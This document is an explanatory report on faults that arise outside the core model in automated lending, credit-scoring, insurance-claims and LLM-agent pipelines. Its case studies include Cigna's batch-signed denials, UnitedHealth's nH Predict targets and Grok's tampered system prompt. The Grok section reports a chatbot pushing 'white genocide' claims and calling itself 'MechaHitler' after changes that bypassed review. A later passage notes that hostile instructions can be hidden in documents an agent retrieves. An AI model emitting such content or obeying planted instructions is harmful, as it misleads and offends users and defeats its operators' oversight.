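Suppose the default rate at an applicant's college pulled their score below the threshold, and the employee chose "insufficient income" because the menu had no entry for colleges. The applicant might wait for a pay rise before reapplying, which would not address the real obstacle. A wrong reason also makes the original fault harder to discover. Applicants who knew their college had counted against them could have complained, perhaps years before the state investigated.

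No test of the underwriting model would have covered the menu of denial reasons. Somebody could have found the missing entries by comparing the model's variables with the reasons on the menu. Checking the automatic reasons takes more work. A reviewer could take a sample of refusals, replace the value cited in each denial letter with a typical one, and see whether the score improved.

### What Earnest agreed to change

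The settlement sets separate requirements for each kind of layer:

| Layer | Records | Tests | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Inventory of training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, at least once a year | Fair-lending tests every year and after certain events | No use of cohort default rates or college rank |
| Knockout rules | Inventory of features, thresholds, dates of use and test results | Fair-lending tests every year and after certain events | A designated steward, and no automatic refusal for lack of a green card |
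| Underwriters' judgment | Documentation of every decision, kept for at least four years | Yearly assessment of decisions and policies | Training, and controls on overrides |
| Adverse action notices | Policies and procedures for accurate, specific reasons | Methods to check each reason on every notice | Methods to ensure that underwriting models are interpretable |

The steward is responsible for testing and documenting the knockout rules, and for maintaining the inventory and data on them. These records are useful because an inventory of models might not include the threshold in a minimum-income rule or the dates when it applied. A reviewer can use those details to work out which version of a rule led to a particular person's refusal.

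Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new underwriting criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. According to the Attorney General's Office, the officer never received a written certification. This lapse and the neglected policy on exceptions support the argument that firms mostly need to carry out the checks they already have. The argument is less persuasive for the drop-down menu, which neither policy clearly covered.

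The settlement does not explicitly require a test of the combined result, so small disparities at each layer could still multiply unnoticed. Earnest must keep the data such a test would need, including each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision and any price offered. The settlement's examples of events that could trigger an extra test include a new or updated model but not a changed cut-off, though the list is open-ended.

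The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest removed the cohort default rate from its refinancing model and two years after the green-card rule ended. It does not include the number of people affected or the size of the racial disparity, so it offers little basis for judging which fault did the most harm.

### Fair credit decisions and lost disputes at Apple Card

Regulators found that the main failures with the Apple Card were outside the underwriting algorithm, which the public had suspected. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions, and Apple designed the app customers used to manage the card. In November 2019, three months after the launch, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience.

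The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It used regression to estimate whether an applicant's sex was related to the result after accounting for other characteristics. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Goldman could also explain its decisions on the people who had complained, citing factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

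Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories. For example, one might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had only one card. A business rule barred authorised users, who can spend on another person's account without a credit check, from the Apple Card. Each spouse therefore had to apply separately, which made the differences in their credit histories more visible.

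The investigation examined actual credit decisions, which makes it stronger evidence than a test of the model's output alone. But it compared people with similar credit characteristics, so it did not measure the effect of differences in those characteristics. The department warned that its findings did not disprove a wider problem of unequal access to credit.

It did criticise the lack of transparency and the handling of appeals, which made customers wait six months to challenge their credit terms. After the publicity, Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands' within days. It also dropped the waiting period. The law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, so these customers had no right to a letter that might have explained the difference in limits.

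#### Disputes that never reached the bank

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency for consumer finance, later found serious failures in the card's dispute process. Its *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes a faulty handoff between Apple and Goldman. Customers disputed a charge by completing a form in the app and sending a message, which Apple had to pass on to Goldman for investigation. On June 25, 2020, Apple added a second form for certain types of dispute, and it did not send those disputes to Goldman if the customer left the second form incomplete.

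This happened tens of thousands of times. Neither company contacted these customers again or investigated their disputes. The first message could already count as a valid billing error notice under US law, but Apple's process treated the dispute as unfinished.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, the bank's board saw an outside assessment four days before the launch. The assessment found "no significant impediments" but described the disputes system as "not fully ready". The contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. After the launch, Goldman failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 letters explaining its decisions on time, or at all. About 124,000 cases involved both failures.

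The damage could spread to other lenders' decisions. Goldman made hundreds of adverse reports to credit bureaus about disputed sums before it had resolved the disputes, so a validated score at another bank could be lower because of a debt the customer did not owe. Testing either bank's credit model would not have found the cause. Following a sample of disputes from the app to the final letter probably would have, especially if the sample included customers who stopped after the first form.

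Both companies accepted the orders without admitting or denying the findings. An Apple spokesperson quoted by Banking Dive strongly disagreed with the CFPB's description of its conduct and said Apple had worked with Goldman to fix the issues quickly. Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million to customers.

The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended Apple's order on September 22, 2025, and waived any alleged failure to comply with it. Apple was less than a year into a five-year period of compliance monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. The CFPB's page *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* showed no termination of Goldman's order as of July 2026.

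Like Apple, a national bank left supervision early. Orrick's *CFPB terminates 2023 consent order against national bank* (2025) reports that the CFPB ended an order over alleged discrimination against people of Armenian origin about three years ahead of schedule. The bank had already paid a $24.5 million penalty and compensated consumers. Early termination leaves the financial deterrent in place but removes the outside monitoring that might detect a repeat.

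### Sound scoring models with wrong data at Equifax

A data supplier can also introduce errors into a pipeline. Equifax, a credit bureau, sells credit reports and scores to lenders. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against it, Equifax changed the code in its Online Model Server on March 17, 2022. Some date-dependent data, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models, including FICO's, used these inputs and produced wrong scores for some consumers. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into a live system. The error lasted until April 8.

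Suppose a model deducts points for late payments in the past 24 months, but the software calculates their age from a fixed date one year ago. A late payment from 30 months ago would then appear to be 18 months old, and the applicant would lose points for it.

Equifax found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. At the invented bank with a soft cut-off of 660, a 25-point error would lower a score of 670 to 645 and send an application to an underwriter that would otherwise have been approved automatically. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), Equifax has emphasised that most scores changed little and that lenders consider other factors. The CFPB found that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms, far fewer than the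 number whose scores were too low.

Testing the scoring model alone would not have revealed the error, because the model worked correctly when it received correct data. Lenders could not have relied on repayment results either, since defaults take months to appear and the error lasted three weeks. Equifax measured the damage by comparing scores calculated with and without the error. A similar comparison before the release, scoring the same consumers with the old and new code, would probably have revealed the changes in scores.

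The lenders that bought these scores could have sent misleading adverse action notices even if their own rules and models had no faults, because a reason that matched the data might not have matched the person's history.

People who tried to correct their credit files faced a problem similar to the one with Earnest's drop-down menu. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month and used numeric codes to tell the companies that supplied the data what each dispute was about. Consumers who complained online could choose only from descriptions that matched less than a quarter of the codes. Some response letters said that Equifax had both verified the information as accurate and deleted it.

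Compensation for the scoring error has taken years. New York settled with Equifax for $725,000 over the error, which Equifax estimated had lowered about 76,000 New Yorkers' scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. On August 17, 2026, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million class settlement, with a final hearing due on January 22, 2027. The class may include about 4 million people. If everyone claimed, each would receive about $25 before legal fees and other costs were deducted.

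Equifax denies wrongdoing in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). The agreement covers anyone for whom Equifax reported an affected score or data item to a third party, so people can claim without showing that they lost a loan because of the error. Equifax identifies these people by comparing the scores.

### Refusals after an automated approval at Wells Fargo

Liability for outcomes is harder to enforce when nobody can identify a common cause. In 2020 Wells Fargo approved 47% of Black homeowners who applied to refinance their mortgages and 72% of white homeowners, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. That is an impact ratio of 0.65. Wells Fargo did not dispute the figures but attributed the difference to legitimate credit-related factors. Unlike New York's analysis of the Apple Card,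 these approval rates do not account for differences between applicants, so they cannot show whether such factors explain the gap.

Applicants who sued Wells Fargo sought to represent at least 119,100 people who had applied for home loans between 2018 and 2022. HousingWire's *Mortgage underwriting algorithm at heart of Wells Fargo's racial disparity lawsuit* reports that an automated system initially "approved" these people but the bank eventually denied them. The system belonged to Wells Fargo, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac (the last two are government-backed companies that buy mortgages). The final denial could therefore have come from another score, a rule or an underwriter. Auditors could have tested the system that gave the first approval and found it fair without learning why the applicants were denied.

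In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let the applicants sue Wells Fargo as a class. Its *Order re Class Certification* found that they had not shown enough in common between their claims. In a passage quoted by Stempel of Reuters, the judge wrote that without some "glue" connecting the reasons for the decisions, there could be no common answer to the question "why was I denied". The ruling did not decide whether the bank discriminated, but it made the mix of possible causes a legal obstacle for the applicants, who would need the bank's records to establish which layer caused each denial.

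## Matching rules, predictions and reviewer targets in insurance

Health insurers refuse payment through pipelines much like those of lenders, but their human reviewers often check refusals rather than approvals. In the bank example, the underwriter stopped a loan that the software had recommended. At a health insurer, software may propose a refusal, and a doctor on the insurer's staff then has to confirm it, because many states require a medical review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. The doctor is the patient's protection against a bad rule or prediction, but how well this works depends on how much time the doctor has and what the insurer rewards.

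### A matching rule and batch signatures at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a claims system called PxDx for more than a decade. The name is short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica and another news outlet, The Capitol Forum, described the system in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. By their account it needs no learned model:

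1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it accepts each one.
2. Software compares the procedure and the diagnosis on a claim with the list.
3. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they do not match, the software marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for Cigna, signs the denial in a batch with many others.

Former employees said that Cigna's medical directors did not open the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the directors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. The reporters could not find out how many claims the system approved, so nobody outside Cigna can calculate the system's denial rate.

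Batch signing also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. An insurer saves money by paying a $200 claim without review if the review would cost $300, but if review costs only a few cents, the insurer saves money by denying every $200 claim it has grounds to deny.

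Cigna made this kind of calculation in 2014 for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which it had been covering without opening any files. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test.

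Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the list, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unneeded or harmful care. He said that manually reviewing every denial would be inefficient. A list of codes cannot take account of anything else in a patient's record, although a carefully written one may be more consistent than a tired doctor. Cigna had also not been reading the files when it paid these claims.

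Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna paid. This case suggests that a doctor who reviews the records can still repeat the rule's logic, though a single case does not establish how often the list is wrong.

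#### What a signature proves

Suppose a matching rule marks 1,000 claims for denial and is wrong about 100 of them. A doctor who spends six minutes on each claim needs 100 hours and might catch 80 of the errors. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the review takes 20 minutes and catches none. In both cases the insurer can show an auditor a doctor's signature on every denial, but in the second case the rule alone determined every outcome.

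An auditor therefore needs to know how long each review took and how often the reviewers disagreed with the software. A disagreement rate of zero is ambiguous, because the rule might be excellent or the doctors might not be reading the claims. The insurer could find out which by adding claims it knows the rule has misjudged and counting how many the doctors catch.

#### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

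Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to call the system a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial withholds payment rather than care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, found the explanation about faster payment hard to believe, because Cigna had already been paying these claims.

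In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. If "algorithm" means a learned model, the reporters' description supports Cigna's denial. PxDx is a business rule, since the same codes always produce the same result. The patient receives the same letter whether a rule or a learned model is used, but an inventory or test that covers only AI could omit PxDx.

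The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, partly because Cigna required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits.

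The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx denials, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Like the Wells Fargo applicants, people whose claims are denied may not be able to tell which part of the pipeline produced the denial.

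A fourth plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Before the month ended, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their class certification brief on October 29, 2026, and that written arguments on it end in March 2027. The court's earlier schedule puts the trial in November 2027, so a ruling on whether these reviews were lawful may not come for a long time.

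### A forecast that became a target at UnitedHealth

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. A patient who leaves hospital after a fall or a stroke may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan has to decide how long to pay. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, bought naviHealth in 2020 and uses it to manage such stays. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the complaint in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the software uses the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, along with a database of 6 million patients.

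The most serious evidence is naviHealth's instructions to its case managers. In 2022 the company told them to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to documents that the health news outlet STAT obtained and Ars Technica described. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

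For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. However, STAT's *Denied by AI* calls the 1% an overall target, so it may have applied to a case manager's average and not to every patient. An average would allow exceptions, but other patients would have to make up for them. If twenty patients each have a predicted stay of 17 days, their total is 340 days, and 1% of that is 3.4 days. If one of them needs ten extra days, the other 19 have to leave a combined 6.6 days early to meet the target.

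#### How a target changes a forecast

A forecast of 17 days normally means that similar patients stay about 17 days on average. Suppose ten such patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25 and 28 days. Their average is 17, so the forecast is as good as a single number can be. The table compares what happens if they stay as long as they need with what happens if the insurer stops paying on day 17 and everyone still there goes home.

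| | Patients stay as long as needed | Payment stops on day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 17.0 days | 14.4 days |
| Average difference between forecast and stay | 5.2 days | 2.6 days |
| Patients who leave too early | 0 | 4 |
| Days of needed care lost | 0 | 26 |

The limit makes the forecast look twice as accurate in any validation that compares predictions with actual stays, because patients who would have stayed longer than predicted now leave earlier. If developers then retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 14.4 days. Stopping payment at that point would reduce the average stay to 13.0 days, although no patient had recovered any faster. No public evidence shows that naviHealth retrained its model on stays it had cut short, but any developer who trains a model on past stays has to consider the possibility.

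Past stays may also be a poor guide to what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher of algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable", in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He said that some people leave a nursing home because they cannot pay or have bad insurance, and that the model learns those inequalities as if they were facts about recovery. Reviewer targets based on the model's predictions then extend those inequalities to new patients.

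#### UnitedHealth's defence

A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company does not use them to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how these decisions are made. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff) follow patients' progress and can approve more care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a patient still needs the facility, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who decides by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan discharges and to help set each case's review dates.

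Even if this description is accurate, the prediction can still affect the result by influencing when reviews are held, since each review is another chance for coverage to end. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, three reviews raise the risk to about 27%. Coordinators also choose which cases the physicians see. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to refer a patient who is about to exceed the prediction, and the physician may never learn about the target.

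Records from another insurer suggest that physicians may not always have ignored the predicted length of stay. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated naviHealth, describe a patient named Walter whose plan, Security Health Plan, had hired the company. Two days before the plan refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. One file from a different plan does not prove that physicians did the same with UnitedHealth's patients, but an auditor could look for evidence by counting how often the reviewers' notes mention the prediction.

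### What the Senate's denial rates measure

In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published denial rates that insurers had not previously disclosed. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

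These are refusals of prior authorization, the plan's approval before a patient enters a facility. They exclude patients whose coverage ended during a stay, as happened to the plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. But naviHealth manages both prior authorization and coverage during a stay, and a January 2022 presentation described a care coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best place for a patient who was still in hospital. UnitedHealth says that physicians never relied on the software to refuse prior authorization requests, and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023.

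Other software could also have contributed to the rise. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that early tests of an "auto authorization" model had produced faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from finding evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, and helping reviewers find valid reasons for denial is a legitimate use of such a tool. The committee could have tested the explanation by asking doctors to review a sample of the extra denials without knowing the model's recommendations. It tentatively approved the model a month later.

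The Senate staff also found changes that required no prediction. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for its reviewers. The staff had no evidence of how much Humana used automation for denials. At CVS, the denial rate for post-acute care stayed roughly level, but the number of requests subject to prior authorization grew by 57.5% while enrolment grew by about 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means about 12% more denials per member. CVS could produce this increase by changing which services require approval, without changing how it judged each request.

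The staff called the pattern troubling regardless of whether technology or human discretion had caused it. They also warned that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp software's recommendations even if the software can only approve requests. A reviewer who sees that the software has not approved a request may take that as a hint to refuse it.

### What the Lokken case can decide

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A jury could find that UnitedHealth broke this promise without deciding whether the predictions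 were accurate or the patients needed more care.

In its *Order* (2026) of March 9, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce records on how its internal AI Review Board oversees nH Predict, and on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It does not have to produce the software's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a good deal about the targets and the human review but be unable to test the model.

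UnitedHealth had argued that the court should first settle whether the company used the software in place of physicians. The court refused to split the case this way, and in March it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, two years before its plans began to use nH Predict. Records from before and after the change should make it easier to see what the software and the targets altered.

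At a hearing on September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The dispute was about a filed-rate defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days after the hearing, denying the central allegations and stating that the court has not certified a class.

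### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate" (Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). That figure is based on the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or an outside judge reversed. According to the complaint, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of them and win 90% of the appeals, there are 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 denials. The appeal figures alone are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if the other denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

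The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who is denied. Patients with strong cases and supportive doctors have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But patients who are confused, exhausted or alone may not appeal even when the insurer is plainly wrong. Some reversals depend on documents the first reviewer did not have, so the original decision may have been reasonable. A low appeal rate is equally weak evidence that the denials were right. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and former employees said many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than fight it.

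Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made a similar inference in a letter to Cigna, ProPublica reported. She cited prior authorization figures showing that about 80% of denials were overturned, and argued that if those figures were at all illustrative, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. But the figures may not apply to PxDx, whose denials come after treatment and involve small sums. The mix of claims and the people who appeal could both be very different.

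A newer example is in a 2026 letter to Humana, which Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Citing reports by the inspector general of the US health department, the senators write that Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% by June 2024, and that almost all of these initial denials were later overturned. This is strong evidence that the first reviews were poor if "almost all" refers to every denial, but much weaker evidence if it refers only to denials that people appealed. The senators ask Humana for the number of appeals, which would help settle the question.

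Insurers could lower their reversal rates without making better decisions. The Senate staff found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials people would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early. It could also approve requests from people likely to appeal and win while still refusing everyone else, which would improve its appeal statistics without helping the remaining patients.

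An insurer or a regulator can estimate an error rate by drawing a random sample of all denials and asking independent doctors to review the full files. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. This method would include people who never appealed, and would work equally well for denials based on a matching rule, a prediction or a doctor's unaided judgment.

### Limits on price changes at Allstate

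In car insurance, a few numbers chosen by managers can matter more than a model's prediction. In 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed an older example, a pricing plan that Allstate had proposed in Maryland. Allstate told the state's regulator that, according to a new risk model, most of its customers there were being charged outdated prices. It proposed to move prices towards the new level within limits, rather than charge everyone the new price at once.

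The two publications found that customers who were due a decrease would have received at most 0.5%. Most of those due an increase would have paid no more than 5% extra, but customers with the most expensive policies could have paid up to 20% extra. In simplified form, and leaving out a further model that Allstate used to predict whether customers would stay, the largest possible move towards the new price is:

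New price = old price × min(max(risk price ÷ old price, 0.995), 1 + *u*)

Here *u* is 0.05 for most customers and 0.20 for the biggest spenders. Suppose the risk model gives two drivers the same price of $1,500. The first currently pays $1,400 and is subject to the 5% limit, so the new price is $1,470. The second currently pays $2,000 and gets a $10 discount, so the new price is $1,990. The second driver pays $520 more for the same risk. Validating the risk model would not reveal this difference, because the model gives both drivers the same price.

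Limits of this kind are reasonable in that a sudden large increase can be hard on a customer, but this explains the limit on increases much better than the limit on decreases. Maryland's regulator rejected the plan as discriminatory before anyone paid these prices, so the case is evidence of how the plan was designed, not of harm to customers. The regulator could find the problem that early because Allstate had to file the whole plan in advance.

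### Claims screening at State Farm

Fraud screening is a less visible layer of claims handling. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that State Farm uses software to screen claims for signs of fraud, and that it sends Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny more often. They rely on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers, in which Black homeowners were more likely than white homeowners to report extra paperwork and longer waits. State Farm disputes the allegations.

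The survey found a difference in what customers reported, but the plaintiffs' explanation for it is still an allegation. Other possible explanations are that human adjusters treated customers differently or that the groups had different kinds of damage. In September 2023 the judge dismissed part of the case but let a claim of disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act go forward. At that stage courts assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the software works or whether it caused the delays.

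An audit of State Farm's final decisions might miss the alleged harm. Suppose an insurer pays 90% of claims from each of two groups, which gives an impact ratio of 1. Its software sends 10% of the first group's claims and 25% of the second group's to an investigation that takes 40 days. This adds an average of 4 days to the first group's wait and 10 days to the second's. To find this difference, an auditor would need the final decisions, the date of every step and a record of why each claim went to an investigator.

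## Prompts, tools and surrounding code in LLM agents

In the payslip example, the scaffolding did little more than pass text to a language model and store the answer. An agent needs far more scaffolding because it works through many steps and acts on other systems. This scaffolding can change at any time, whereas a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same until its developer trains it again. Several well-documented failures of chatbots and agents in 2025 and 2026 started in the scaffolding or in the servers that run the model.

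### How scaffolding shapes what an agent does

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or use an earlier conversation unless other software makes that possible. Suppose the invented bank has an agent that answers applicants' questions and corrects mistakes in their files. When an applicant writes that the income on file is wrong, the scaffolding runs a loop:

1. It assembles the input. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the company writes and users normally do not see), the conversation so far, stored notes about the applicant, pages retrieved from the policy manual, and descriptions of the tools available.
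2. It sends the input to the model, with settings such as how much reasoning to do before answering.
3. A parser, which is code that finds the parts of the output that software can act on, picks out a request to use a tool, such as "set income to 4000".
4. Hard-coded checks compare the request with the agent's permissions. If they allow it, the software changes the file and adds the result to the input.
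5. The loop repeats until the output contains no more tool requests. The applicant then receives the final text.

A change to any of these parts can alter the agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same:

| Part | A possible change | A possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A manager limits answers to 50 words | Answers leave out the deadline for sending documents |
| Retrieved documents | The search returns last year's policy manual | The agent quotes an old income limit |
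| Memory | Software deletes older messages to save money | The agent asks for a payslip that the applicant has already sent |
| Tool permissions | The agent can edit the whole file instead of one field | A mistaken request can erase the credit history |
| Output parsing | The parser reads "4.000" as four | The file shows an income of $4 |
| Retries | Software repeats a request until the answer has the right format | Nobody sees an earlier answer that raised a doubt |
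| Hard-coded checks | A programmer removes the limit on the size of an income correction | A typing error of one extra zero goes through |

Retries can change an approval rate. Suppose that for a borderline loan a model outputs "approve" in 50% of runs, "decline" in 20%, and a sentence about a missing document in the other 30%. If the software accepts only the first two answers and repeats the request otherwise, the chance of approval becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. If it instead sends every badly formatted answer to an underwriter, 50% of such loans are approved automatically and the underwriter reviews 30%. An evaluation of one set-up would therefore not describe the other, and scaffolding can change benchmark scores for the same reason.

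Retrieved documents carry a further risk, because an outsider can hide hostile instructions in a text that the agent will read.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours on May 14, 2025, it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media added this explanation to its article *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

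xAI's Grok kept talking about "white genocide" after an unauthorized change to its system prompt. Users found the fault, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it, according to Digital Money Box's *Grok 'white genocide' rant due to unauthorized prompt change*. The weakness was therefore in the control over who could edit the prompt, which evaluating the model beforehand could not have revealed. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

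Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI again blamed something other than the model, this time an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that was active for 16 hours and "independent of the underlying language model". The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

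Upstream code runs before the model and can add text to its input. In Grok's case, it added old instructions, some of which Storyboard18 listed in *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. One was not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another was to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. Either could be read as a note on style, but together they amount to a request for more extremism when the model is replying to an extremist post.

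Publishing the system prompt after the May incident was an improvement, but it helps outsiders only if the published file contains everything the model receives. Instructions that other code adds while the program runs may not appear in that file.

In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what checks xAI had introduced after May and whether evaluations before the May 14 and July 4 updates had shown warning signs. According to xAI, the July fault was introduced three days after the July 4 update, so even a thorough evaluation of that release might have come too early to catch it.

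The posts then affected a newer model through its search tool. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI said it responded by adjusting its prompts. The fault depended on what other people had recently put on the web, so the model could have passed a test with the same question a month earlier.

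### When users notice a decline before the tests do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of two periods when users complained that its models had got worse. In August and September 2025, the cause was the servers. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- Software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once.
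- A wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, interfered with the way Haiku 3.5 selects its next word. This lasted almost two weeks.

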